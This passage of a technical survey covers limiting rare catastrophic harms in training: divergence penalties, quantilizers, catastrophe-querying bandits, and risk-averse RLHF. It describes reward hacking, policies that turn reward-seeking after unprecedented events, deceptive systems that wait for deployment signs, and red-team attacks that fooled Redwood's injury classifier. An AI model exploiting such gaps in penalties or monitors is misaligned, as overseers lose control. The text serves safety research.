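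This is moderately good evidence that those two reward models had light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and measured rewards rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues think error and true reward are probably not independent in practice. They suspect this dependence explains why earlier work found true quality falling under heavy training on small reward models. A light tail would not prevent a decline caused by dependence.

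### Penalties stronger than KL

One response is to penalise large ratios more heavily. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π0 under π, minus 1. It averages the ratio itself where KL averages the logarithm, so an output that becomes a million times likelier contributes in proportion to a million instead of 13.8. A short calculation shows what this achieves. The change in the average of any quantity X is the average under π0 of (π/π0 − 1) times X's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

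|E_π[X] − E_π0[X]| ≤ √χ² × (standard deviation of X under π0).

The error is therefore bounded whenever the cost has finite variance, whereas the KL bound requires a finite exponential average. For a harm of cost 1 and probability one in a million, the standard deviation is 0.001. A χ² limit of 99, equivalent to a Rényi divergence limit of log 100 at order 2, then allows the expected cost to rise by about 0.01, as in the table.

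Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a guarantee on this. They assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy. If the learned reward improves by A, then the true reward improves by at least

(1/r)(A − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

with both improvements in standard deviations under the reference policy. The guarantee requires that the trained policy do nothing the reference policy never does.

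In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat the same assumption as a game in which an opponent may pick any true reward with correlation r to the learned one. They solve for the worst choice, and the guaranteed improvement becomes rA − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − A²). With r = 0.8, A = 1 and χ² = 1.5, this is 0.38, compared with 0.33 from the formula of Laidlaw and colleagues. In experiments, policies trained against this opponent had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier method. Outside the reference policy's range, nothing limits the opponent's choice of reward, as in Taylor's theorem.

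The correlation between learned and true reward can stay high even when the learned reward misses a rare catastrophe. Suppose the learned reward is perfect except that it ignores a one-in-a-million harm, whose cost is 100 times the standard deviation of the learned reward. The correlation is still 0.995. At χ² = 99, the trained policy could produce the harm 1 percent of the time, which would lower the average true reward by a full standard deviation. A sample of 100,000 outputs would probably not contain the harm at all, in which case the measured correlation would be 1.

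Laidlaw and colleagues tested the KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a small one for training. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. This gap is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. In the paper's figures, however, chi-squared worked over a wider range of settings than KL.

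The Rényi divergences put all these limits on one scale. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer limits. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a limit at any order above 1 keeps the learned reward finite even for heavy-tailed rewards, provided that their probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. A KL limit does not guarantee this when θ is below 1.

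Power laws fall outside that family, but for many of them a limit on the Rényi divergence of sufficiently high order still bounds the average. By Hölder's inequality, the bound at order α is finite if the average of |X| raised to the power α/(α − 1) is finite. For the tail 1/x², this requires an order above 2. At order 4 with a limit of log 100, no policy can raise the average from 2 to more than about 72. If no output may become more than 100 times likelier, the bound is 20, the CVaR from earlier. A KL limit gives no finite bound for this tail.

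Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy under each limit. It gives no probability to outputs whose reward is below some threshold t and weights the rest by (reward − t)^(1/(α − 1)). At order α = 2, the weight grows linearly with reward, whereas under KL it grows exponentially. As α increases, the exponent approaches zero, so the weights above the threshold become nearly equal and the policy approaches a quantilizer.

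Best-of-n sampling, a common shortcut, gives almost the same protection without any training. The model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. The pick can be catastrophic only if at least one of the n answers is, so the probability of a catastrophic pick is at most n times the probability for a single answer. With 100 answers, a one-in-a-million catastrophe has a probability of at most one in ten thousand, however badly the reward model misjudges it. Zhang and colleagues show that the average reward of best-of-n policies also grows slowly for the family of tails they study.

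In their experiments, they trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with rewards from a small reward model and scored the results with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the training rewards to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score first rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off.

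They then tried a more realistic source of extreme rewards, in which the policy searches for nonsensical token sequences that a reward model scores highly. Again the second model's score rose and then fell under KL, but levelled off under Rényi divergence of orders 2 and 4. Both experiments used the same penalty coefficient for every order. Since Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, the higher orders also penalized the policy more heavily overall, which may explain part of their advantage. Both experiments used another reward model as the judge, so neither measured real harm.

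Some developers apply no penalty of this kind. *DAPO* (2025) drops the KL term when training a model to write long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that the model has to move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward with a check of the final answer, which removes one source of error. But without the KL term, none of the guarantees above limits harms that the check does not cover.

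### When the reference policy is only an imitation

All these limits are relative to the reference policy π0. If π0 causes a catastrophe once in a hundred outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it every time. A designer might accept that risk if π0 came from carefully chosen human demonstrators, but a base model only imitates the people whose text it learned from. Cohen and colleagues argue that keeping a policy close to such an imitation may do nothing to keep it close to the people.

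Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but an imitation of that person takes it with probability 0.005. The imitation fits the person very well, since the person's KL divergence from it is only 0.005 nats. A trained policy identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so small values for the first two divergences do not bound the third.

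The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every possible program for the person's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then acts to maximize reward, so data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives the switching programs a combined weight of at least about one in a million. A trained policy can then switch to the reward-seeking behaviour when the event occurs, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 13.9 nats.

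That cost doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen or on how long the new behaviour lasts. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. A limit on probability ratios works better in the example. A quantilizer that ranks whole lifetimes of behaviour with q = 0.01 could raise a probability of one in a million to at most one in ten thousand.

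Real language models are not ideal imitators of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues tested the argument by training an agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral did not assign very low probability to simple behaviours in unfamiliar situations, and the agent exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would keep the unfamiliar actions out of the reference policy.

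### Limits that compound over many choices

A quantilizer that makes one choice multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If it chooses again at every step, these factors multiply. With q = 0.1, six steps can make a sequence of actions a million times more likely, so a sequence that the reference policy follows once in a million attempts could become certain. Ranking complete plans instead keeps the factor at 10, but requires sampling and scoring them.

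KL divergences add up across tokens, so a seemingly strict average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. By the same calculation as in the table, that is enough to raise the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to about 0.76.

Small changes can also accumulate through their effects on the world. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step had action probabilities close to the reference policy's, yet its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise a policy for differing from the reference policy in how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

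On this task the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training without any penalty gave −599. Chi-squared penalties on action probabilities gave −74.8, and those on how often the policy visits states and actions gave −47.6. The developer has to estimate these visit frequencies with an additional network, which will have had few training examples of states that the reference policy rarely reaches.

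### How much a quantilizer gives up

One could object that a quantilizer is only a weak optimiser. Picking the best of 1,024 random actions takes 10 bits of selection, and a perfect optimiser that could output only 10 bits would be similarly limited. If the reference distribution covers all short computer programs, a disastrous 20-bit program that scores well has a probability of about one in a million, and a quantilizer with q much smaller than that will probably run it. The protection therefore comes from the reference policy as well as from q. If the reference policy is based on human demonstrations, 10 bits of selection pick out a very good human action.

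The quality of that action is also limited. If the quality of the demonstrations is normally distributed, the best 1 percent average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best one in a million average 4.9. Choosing from the best one in a million instead of the best 1 percent raises average quality by 2.3 standard deviations but multiplies the upper bound on hidden cost by 10,000. The method therefore suits tasks on which a very good human performance is enough, but not tasks that need something no demonstrator would produce.

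For single answers, a developer can approximate a quantilizer by sampling many outputs and choosing at random among the best. This takes a lot of compute for long tasks, because each sample is a complete attempt and a small q requires a great many samples. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer directly would avoid this sampling, but how to do that is an open problem, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter. An approximation can also fall short of the theorem, as Carey's pinball quantilizers did when they performed worse than plain imitation.

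## Learning which outputs are catastrophic by asking

A quantilizer limits hidden harm without identifying which outputs are harmful. If people can recognise a catastrophe, a learner can query them about examples before any real harm occurs. Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), introduced earlier for its definition of a catastrophe, sets out a framework for this.

An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent saw and did. An oracle, such as a quality analyst, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. It can also judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has acted in the world. During a real episode there is no time to consult the oracle, and one catastrophic transcript means the whole attempt has failed.

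Christiano measures an algorithm by its probability of failing in this way and by its total reward if it does not fail. An exponential criterion would combine the two into one number. In the online version of the problem, the agent must avoid catastrophes from its first real episode. In the batch version, it first trains on many episodes without penalty for catastrophes, and only its behaviour in a later test counts.

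The oracle should condemn a transcript only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation that could plausibly arise. If the oracle judged transcripts only by their outcomes, a hostile environment could produce a disaster whatever the agent did, and Christiano's assumption that some policy is never catastrophic would fail. A human analyst may see nothing wrong with a powerful system's harmful action, so Christiano wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

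### Searching before each episode

The problem would be easy if the designer could ask unlimited questions. Before each episode, the designer would run the agent in every possible environment. If any transcript were catastrophic, the designer would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again. A competent learner needs only a limited number of these corrections. The obstacle is the search, because if the agent can receive ten different observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences over 20 steps.

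Christiano replaces the full search with a red team, an adversary that plays the part of the environment and tries to cause a catastrophe. Each time it succeeds, the transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with +1. Once the adversary has failed N times in a row, the agent moves on to a real episode.

With N = 1,000, an agent that fails against this adversary once in a thousand games still passes 37 percent of the time. A larger N would catch that agent, but not one whose failures the adversary never provokes. Christiano saw serious problems with the approach and did not expect it to work by itself.

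### Knowing roughly where to look

*Online Learning 2* describes an idea from Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, for making the search more efficient. The idea is to treat the task as a bandit problem, in which a learner uses trials to find the best of K options, called arms. Here each arm is a complete policy. The learner first explores freely, in simulation or with overseers judging the results, and then commits to one arm for deployment.

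An arm's payoff on an input is its reward minus 1/τ times its probability of catastrophe, where τ is the risk tolerance. At τ = 10⁻⁶, a catastrophe that is certain to happen subtracts a million units of reward. At least one arm carries no risk of catastrophe. The learner is given how often each input occurs in deployment and, for each arm, a guess at how catastrophes are distributed across inputs. The guess may be poor, but it must give each input at least 1/a of its true probability among that arm's catastrophes, for some known constant a.

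Suppose an arm causes a catastrophe on one input in a million. If the learner draws inputs as they occur in deployment, it needs about three million queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing a catastrophe. If it draws from its guess and a = 1,000, at least one draw in a thousand is catastrophic, so about 3,000 queries are enough for the same chance. If the catastrophe rate is one in a billion, the first number rises to about three billion and the second stays at about 3,000.

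This is importance sampling that uses the guess in place of a more harmful model. The learner caps each reweighted penalty at a(b + ε), where b is the largest possible reward and ε is the shortfall in payoff the designer will accept.

The cap keeps the penalties in a manageable range without making a dangerous arm look better than the riskless one. If an arm's true average penalty is at most b + ε, no sampled penalty exceeds the cap, so the cap doesn't change the average. If the true average is higher, the capped average is still at least b + ε, so the arm's payoff is −ε or less and the riskless arm is the better choice.

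Ignoring constants, the number of queries needed is

K(b + a(b + ε))² log(1/δ)/ε²,

where δ is the permitted probability of choosing a bad arm. With ten arms, a = 1,000, b = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.6 billion. A standard bandit method would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ at τ = 10⁻⁶, and more at smaller τ, whereas τ does not appear in the new bound. In the comments, one of the authors calls the dependence on a² almost certainly unnecessary.

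The chosen arm may still cause a catastrophe with probability up to (b + ε)τ per input, or 1.1 in a million here. Over a million inputs, that allows a 67 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. The designer should therefore set τ far below one over the number of uses. This requires no extra queries, but it does require a guess that covers every arm's catastrophes, and *Online Learning 2* says such a guess may be very hard to get. Exploration could also cause real harm if the system can escape its simulation.

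### When an adversary sets the risks

Carey's sequel removes the separate exploration phase. In each of T rounds, the learner announces its probability of choosing each arm. An adversary sees these probabilities, then sets every arm's reward and catastrophe risk for that round. The learner draws an arm and tosses a biased coin to decide whether to query. If it queries, it sees the arm's reward and risk but earns nothing and does no harm. Otherwise, it receives the payoff, including any catastrophe, without observing it.

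The ideal query probability is the arm's risk divided by zτ, capped at 1, where z is a number the designer picks. The learner doesn't know the risk, so Carey assumes the learner has an estimate of the ideal probability that is never too low, and that the estimates sum to at most a constant multiple of the sum of the ideal probabilities. Any arm with a risk above zτ then always triggers a query, so the catastrophe risk in a round without a query is at most zτ.

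The learner chooses its arms with Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, using penalties capped at z instead of 1/τ. Its regret is how far its total payoff falls short of the best single arm's. With z = T^(1/6) and a minimum query rate of T^(−1/6), both the regret and the number of queries are on the order of T^(5/6) with high probability, whatever τ is. Ignoring constants, the learner makes 100,000 queries in a million rounds, or one every ten rounds, and the rate falls to one in a hundred when the run is 10¹² rounds long.

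Carey suggests values of τ around 10⁻²⁰. With z = 10, a round without a query then has a catastrophe risk of at most 10⁻¹⁹, and a million such rounds have a total risk of at most 10⁻¹³. But the learner must query when the risk is above 10⁻¹⁹, without querying too often when it is far below. Estimating risk that accurately is most of the problem. The proof also needs an arm that is always safe, such as standing still for a robot, and a car in traffic may not have one.

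### What exponential weights track

Exp3 belongs to a family of algorithms that use exponential weights, and their formula closely resembles entropic risk. In the simplest version, the learner sees every arm's cost after each round. It then chooses arm i with probability proportional to exp(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the arm's accumulated cost and η is the learning rate. The analysis follows the quantity

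m = −(1/η) log[(exp(−ηL₁) + … + exp(−ηL_K)) / K].

This is the formula for combining candidate costs, with λ = −η. The minus sign makes it a soft minimum, which lies between the lowest total cost, L\*, and L\* + log(K)/η.

If costs lie between 0 and 1, each round raises m by at least the learner's expected cost minus η/8. Adding this up over T rounds gives

expected total cost ≤ L\* + log(K)/η + ηT/8.

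The best choice of η is √(8 log(K)/T), which limits the expected regret to √(T log(K)/2). For ten arms and a million rounds, η is 0.0043 and the expected regret is at most 1,073.

Raising the learning rate η moves m from the average over arms toward the best arm, much as raising λ moves entropic risk from the average over outcomes toward the worst outcome. But each Lᵢ is an ordinary sum of losses, so η does not make the algorithm averse to variable losses. Suppose one arm has a loss of 0.01 in every round, while another has a loss of 1 in one round in a hundred and zero otherwise. After a million rounds both totals are about 10,000, so the algorithm does not favor the steady arm at any η, except through chance fluctuations.

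A limit on regret, like Christiano's low-stakes guarantee, does little to constrain any single round. A limit of 1,073 allows a thousand catastrophes with a loss of 1 each, and raising that loss raises the limit in proportion.

One could make the algorithm risk-averse by using exp(λC) − 1 as the cost. At λ = 20, that cost can reach 485 million. Even if one arm always has C = 0, the bound allows an average transformed cost of about 520,000 over a million rounds, which corresponds to an entropic risk of 0.66 when the worst possible value is 1.

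Low expected regret does not ensure that very large regret is rare. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design for Online Learning*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu treat low expected regret and rare large regret as separate properties and design bandit policies that have both.

### Asking a mentor what to do

An agent can also ask what to do instead of how dangerous something is. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that may ask a mentor to show the right action for the current input. They want the total chance of catastrophe, beyond the mentor's own, to approach zero as the run gets longer, whereas the usual goal in online learning is only for the average regret per round to approach zero.

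If the share of rounds in which the agent asks its mentor a question goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others.

For example, suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds divided into 10,000 sections. It asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections, and there it can only guess between two actions. Suppose also that a wrong guess causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 0.000025, which the proof's assumptions allow. With about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has about a one in 80,000 chance of finishing without a catastrophe.

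The agent can achieve this goal if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and if an action that is right for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. The agent uses exponential weights to predict the mentor's action. It also asks the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the predicted action. The weights keep wrong predictions rare, and the distance test limits the danger of each one. Each candidate policy's weight depends only on how many times it has disagreed with the mentor, so a fatal disagreement lowers the weight no more than a trivial one.

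*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions can permanently change their situation. If n numbers describe a situation, the regret and the number of questions over T rounds are both of the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds take about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and 530,000 when n = 10. The corresponding bounds on the added chance of catastrophe are 0.03 and 0.53. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

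In an earlier paper, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) let an agent delegate individual decisions to an advisor. The agent must avoid traps, which are states from which it can never recover the lost reward. The advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and discards those that become improbable. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates. If the true hypothesis has not been discarded, no action that passes this test leads into a trap.

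For an effective horizon of h steps, the number of delegations grows like h^(1/4), so 100 million steps would take about 100 delegations, ignoring constants. The shortfall from the best possible average reward shrinks like h^(−1/4). But the constants can be enormous. The shortfall bound contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 10¹² steps. Kosoy's advisor may be mediocre because the agent can learn to outperform it, whereas the later results guarantee only that the agent comes close to the mentor's performance.

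### The 2022 reliability experiment

Christiano proposed an experiment to test the red-team approach, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried it out. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model that continued stories by one sentence. They defined a "catastrophe" as a sentence in which a character was injured. They trained a classifier with 304 million parameters to reject such sentences, and human labellers served as the oracle.

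After initial training, the classifier also learned from three kinds of adversarial examples. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then rewrote other injurious passages with a tool that suggested word changes to fool the classifier. The filter rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2 percent chance of being injurious, which removed a quarter of the harmless sentences. Raters still found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

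| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Failures per 100,000 filtered outputs | Minutes to find a failure with the tool | Minutes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 | 3.0 | 13 | 20 |
| After adversarial training | 2 | 2.2 | 26 | 44 |

Without a filter, about 2.4 percent of sentences were injurious, so even the first classifier cut the rate by a factor of about 800. Adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure but had no measurable effect on the failure rate in random samples. The 95 percent intervals for the failure rates before and after this training were 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6 per 100,000, and Ziegler and colleagues think these are probably too narrow. If the true rates were 3.0 and 2.2 per 100,000, confirming the difference by random sampling would take roughly six million labelled outputs from each system, and the team had labelled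 100,033 in all.

If an injury has cost 1, the entropic risk at λ = 20 is 0.81 without the filter, 0.48 with the first classifier and 0.46 with the last. The filter removes over 99.8 percent of the injuries but less than half of the entropic risk, because at this λ even three injuries in 100,000 outputs count heavily.

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler matched each kind of measurement to a way a deceptive system might fail. Random sampling addresses a system that misbehaves at random, but so rarely that training would probably never reveal it, and adversarial search addresses one that waits to misbehave until it sees a clear sign that it is in deployment. He also suggested defining catastrophe narrowly but training the system to avoid a wider range of outputs, which would leave a safety margin.

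Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), judged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim, which was a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague got the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier assigned the sentence a 0.10 percent chance of being injurious.

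He thought a better-run project might still succeed. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, so the classifier had little training on blatant injuries. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. A small classifier can miss an injury because it misunderstands the story, whereas the catastrophes that worry him most require a capable system to do something deliberate and difficult. Redwood next turned to simpler tasks where a program could check for failures.

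In the comments on dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 also misjudged the exploding-eyes passage when asked directly, but recognised the injury when told to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a different model's success on this passage was unsurprising, since the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier. A fair test would measure how long it takes to find a failure in that model using the same tools.

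## What risk-sensitive training of language models has shown

Redwood's project filtered a model's outputs without changing the model. Other groups have changed the training objective so that bad outcomes count for more than they do in an average, using CVaR, quantiles, comparisons of whole cost distributions, or entropic risk. Only some of these methods use an exponential, and they apply it to something other than the harm in the model's own outputs. DARC, for instance, applies it across raters, and RVPO applies it across criteria. No experiment described here takes the exponential of harm over all of a model's outputs and then measures how often catastrophes occur.

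### Training on the worst answers

The training described earlier, with a reward model and a KL penalty, is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) made it risk-averse in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. In each round, the model completes a batch of prompts, and training uses only the fraction α of whole completions with the lowest scores, which approximates CVaR.

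A model trained only on failures from the start may never learn what counts as a success. The method therefore starts with a model already fine-tuned on positive text, uses the full batch at first, and gradually shrinks it.

Most of the experiments used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone. The other two were to continue Wikipedia comments (the Jigsaw dataset) and passages from RealToxicityPrompts without toxic language. Classifiers scored the results. The table gives average scores on the most difficult prompts from a sample of 5,000, and higher scores are better. Quark is an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behaviour.

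| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | Quark | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −2.01 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw | 0.53 | 1.69 | 1.52 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.59 | 2.83 |

The toxicity results are more reliable than the film-review results, because toxicity scores varied by less than 0.1 between training runs. On film reviews, the standard deviation was 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version, which is large compared with the 0.72 gap between the two methods. In a single run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the film-review score improved from −1.51 to −1.11.

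The loss of fluency was small. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of good text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Cutting α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score over all 5,000 prompts from 1.57 to 1.76, and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Higher perplexity may mean the risk-averse models had moved further from the reference policy. If so, ordinary RLHF with a weaker KL penalty might have closed part of the gap.

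Chaudhary and colleagues define the tail in their experiment as a set of difficult inputs. For film reviews, these are prompts whose own sentiment score was −2.5 or lower, and the researchers average the scores of the completions. Failures on such prompts are common, and a terrible answer to an ordinary prompt would not be counted in the tail.

Such an answer would also have little effect on the objective. With α = 0.2, CVaR multiplies the contribution of a rare harm by at most five, so a one-in-a-million harm with a loss of 1 contributes at most 0.000005. The results support the method as a reasonable way to reduce frequent toxicity.

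### Comparing whole distributions of cost

A CVaR objective depends on one fraction α. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead compare the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's, quantile by quantile. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the cost that 90 percent of outputs do not exceed. If every quantile of the trained model's costs is at least as low as the reference policy's, the trained model is at least as safe by any criterion that depends only on the distribution of costs and never improves when a cost rises. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

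Exact dominance is too strict a test for most pairs of models. Their method, RAD, therefore adds up the improvements. If Q₀(q) and Q(q) are the quantiles of the reference policy and the trained model, the constraint is

average over q of w(q) × max(0, Q₀(q) − Q(q)) ≥ κ,

where w(q) says how much each quantile counts. The baseline was Safe RLHF, which maximises reward subject to a limit on the average cost. The reference policy had an average cost of about 0. Chittepu and colleagues set κ = 10 for RAD and a limit of −10 for Safe RLHF, so both methods asked for an improvement of ten units.

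With equal weights, however, the RAD constraint is weaker than the limit on the average, because it counts the quantiles that improve and ignores those that get worse. Suppose a model lowers the cost of 99.9 percent of outputs by 10.1 and raises the cost of the worst 0.1 percent by 1,000. The improvements total 10.09, so the model satisfies RAD. Its average cost falls by only 9.09, so it fails Safe RLHF's test. Any model that passes Safe RLHF's test also passes RAD's, because the fall in the average equals the improvements minus the deteriorations.

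Chittepu and colleagues state that the full guarantee holds only if the deteriorations reach zero, and they report that these typically approach zero near the end of training. They could observe this only for the quantiles they could estimate, so it is weak evidence about an output too rare to appear in the sample.

Other weightings emphasise the high-cost quantiles. One is misleadingly called exponential, since its weight, 3 exp(3q)/(exp(3) − 1), depends on the rank of a cost and ignores its size. The weight never exceeds 3.2, so a one-in-a-million harm of cost 1 contributes at most 0.0000032. For the same harm, the CVaR weighting, which averages over the worst tenth, gives 0.00001, and entropic risk at λ = 20 gives 0.31.

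The experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B using reward and cost models trained on the BeaverTails preference data. The cost model also evaluated safety on the BeaverTails test prompts. For HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with Safe RLHF's. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Weighting | Safe answers on BeaverTails | HarmBench, less harmful than Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
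|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| Near the 0.9 quantile only | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Linear | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| Power | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |
| Exponential in rank | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% | 25% / 50% / 26% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the reference policy. The equal weighting did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected from the weaker constraint. Five weightings that emphasise high costs did one to four points better on BeaverTails. On HarmBench the differences were small, often no larger than the variation between runs.

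The most convincing result is that the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost over the worst tenth of outputs. Training therefore shifted effort towards the part of the distribution that the weights emphasised. The CVaR, single-quantile and linear versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF, beating it less than half the time on the learned reward, while the other versions were about level with it.

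The same cost model guided training and graded the BeaverTails answers, so a harm it fails to detect would count as safe in both training and evaluation. An independent judge evaluated the HarmBench answers, but it only picked the less harmful of two answers.

The method in *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify an improvement at one or more chosen quantiles, possibly for several kinds of reward at once. It then adds terms to the reward to enforce those targets. In conversation and code-generation tasks, the method improved quality at the targeted tails and maintained overall performance.

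A quantile does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. A target for the worst 1 percent is the same whether the worst answer in a million is an insult or working instructions for a weapon. A user could set the target at the one-in-a-million quantile, but estimating it from ordinary samples would take millions of answers. The conformal method of Chen and colleagues has a similar limitation.

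### Risk measures over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so one can also apply a risk measure at every token. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Ra-DPO. Ra-DPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A later method from the same group, RSA, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*). Both methods have CVaR and entropic versions.

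These are the experiments closest to the exponential criterion, so it matters what the exponential covers. In the training loss, the random quantity at each token is log(π0/π), where π0 is the reference policy's probability for the token and π is the trained model's. (In RSA's safety stage, the model trained for helpfulness takes the place of the reference policy.) The average of this quantity under π0 is a KL divergence. Taking its entropic risk instead gives

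(1/λ) log E_π0[(π0/π)^λ],

which is exactly the Rényi divergence of order 1 + λ. The methods add up these divergences along an answer and penalise the total for the rejected answer relative to the preferred one. The entropic version is thus a stricter penalty on drift from the reference policy, and the harmfulness of the text does not appear in the term.

Limits like those in a quantilizer prevent training from making an output much more likely, whereas this divergence grows when training makes a token much less likely. With λ = 1, raising a harmful token's probability from one in a million to 1 percent produces a divergence of only 0.01 nats, while the reverse change produces 4.6 nats. The penalty therefore does little to prevent a rare harmful token from becoming common.

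The derivation of RSA's loss also includes an unjustified step, which replaces the negative of a quantity's risk with the risk of its negative. The two are equal when the risk measure is an average, but with entropic risk the replacement turns risk aversion into risk-seeking. Treating the loss as a heuristic and judging it by its results is safer.

A fully recursive CVaR could respond to rare answers. If each step averages over the worst 95 percent of the probability, it can multiply a token's probability by 1/0.95. Over 300 tokens, these factors compound to about 4.8 million, enough to make a one-in-a-million answer dominate. The training losses add the token terms separately, so the factors do not compound.

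Zhang and colleagues tested Ra-DPO on film reviews with GPT-2 Large and on the Anthropic HH dialogues with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Ra-DPO kept the trained models closer to the reference policy than TDPO, an earlier token-level method, did, and it usually predicted human preferences at least as well. On the HH data, this held for both the CVaR and the entropic versions. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the better variant of Ra-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7 percent, against 52.2 percent for the matching variant of TDPO and 44.7 percent for DPO. The paper names both GPT-4 Turbo and a 12-billion-parameter Open Assistant model as the opponent, but the second is far more plausible for models this small. Ra-DPO therefore appears not to reduce helpfulness, but none of these tests measured harm.

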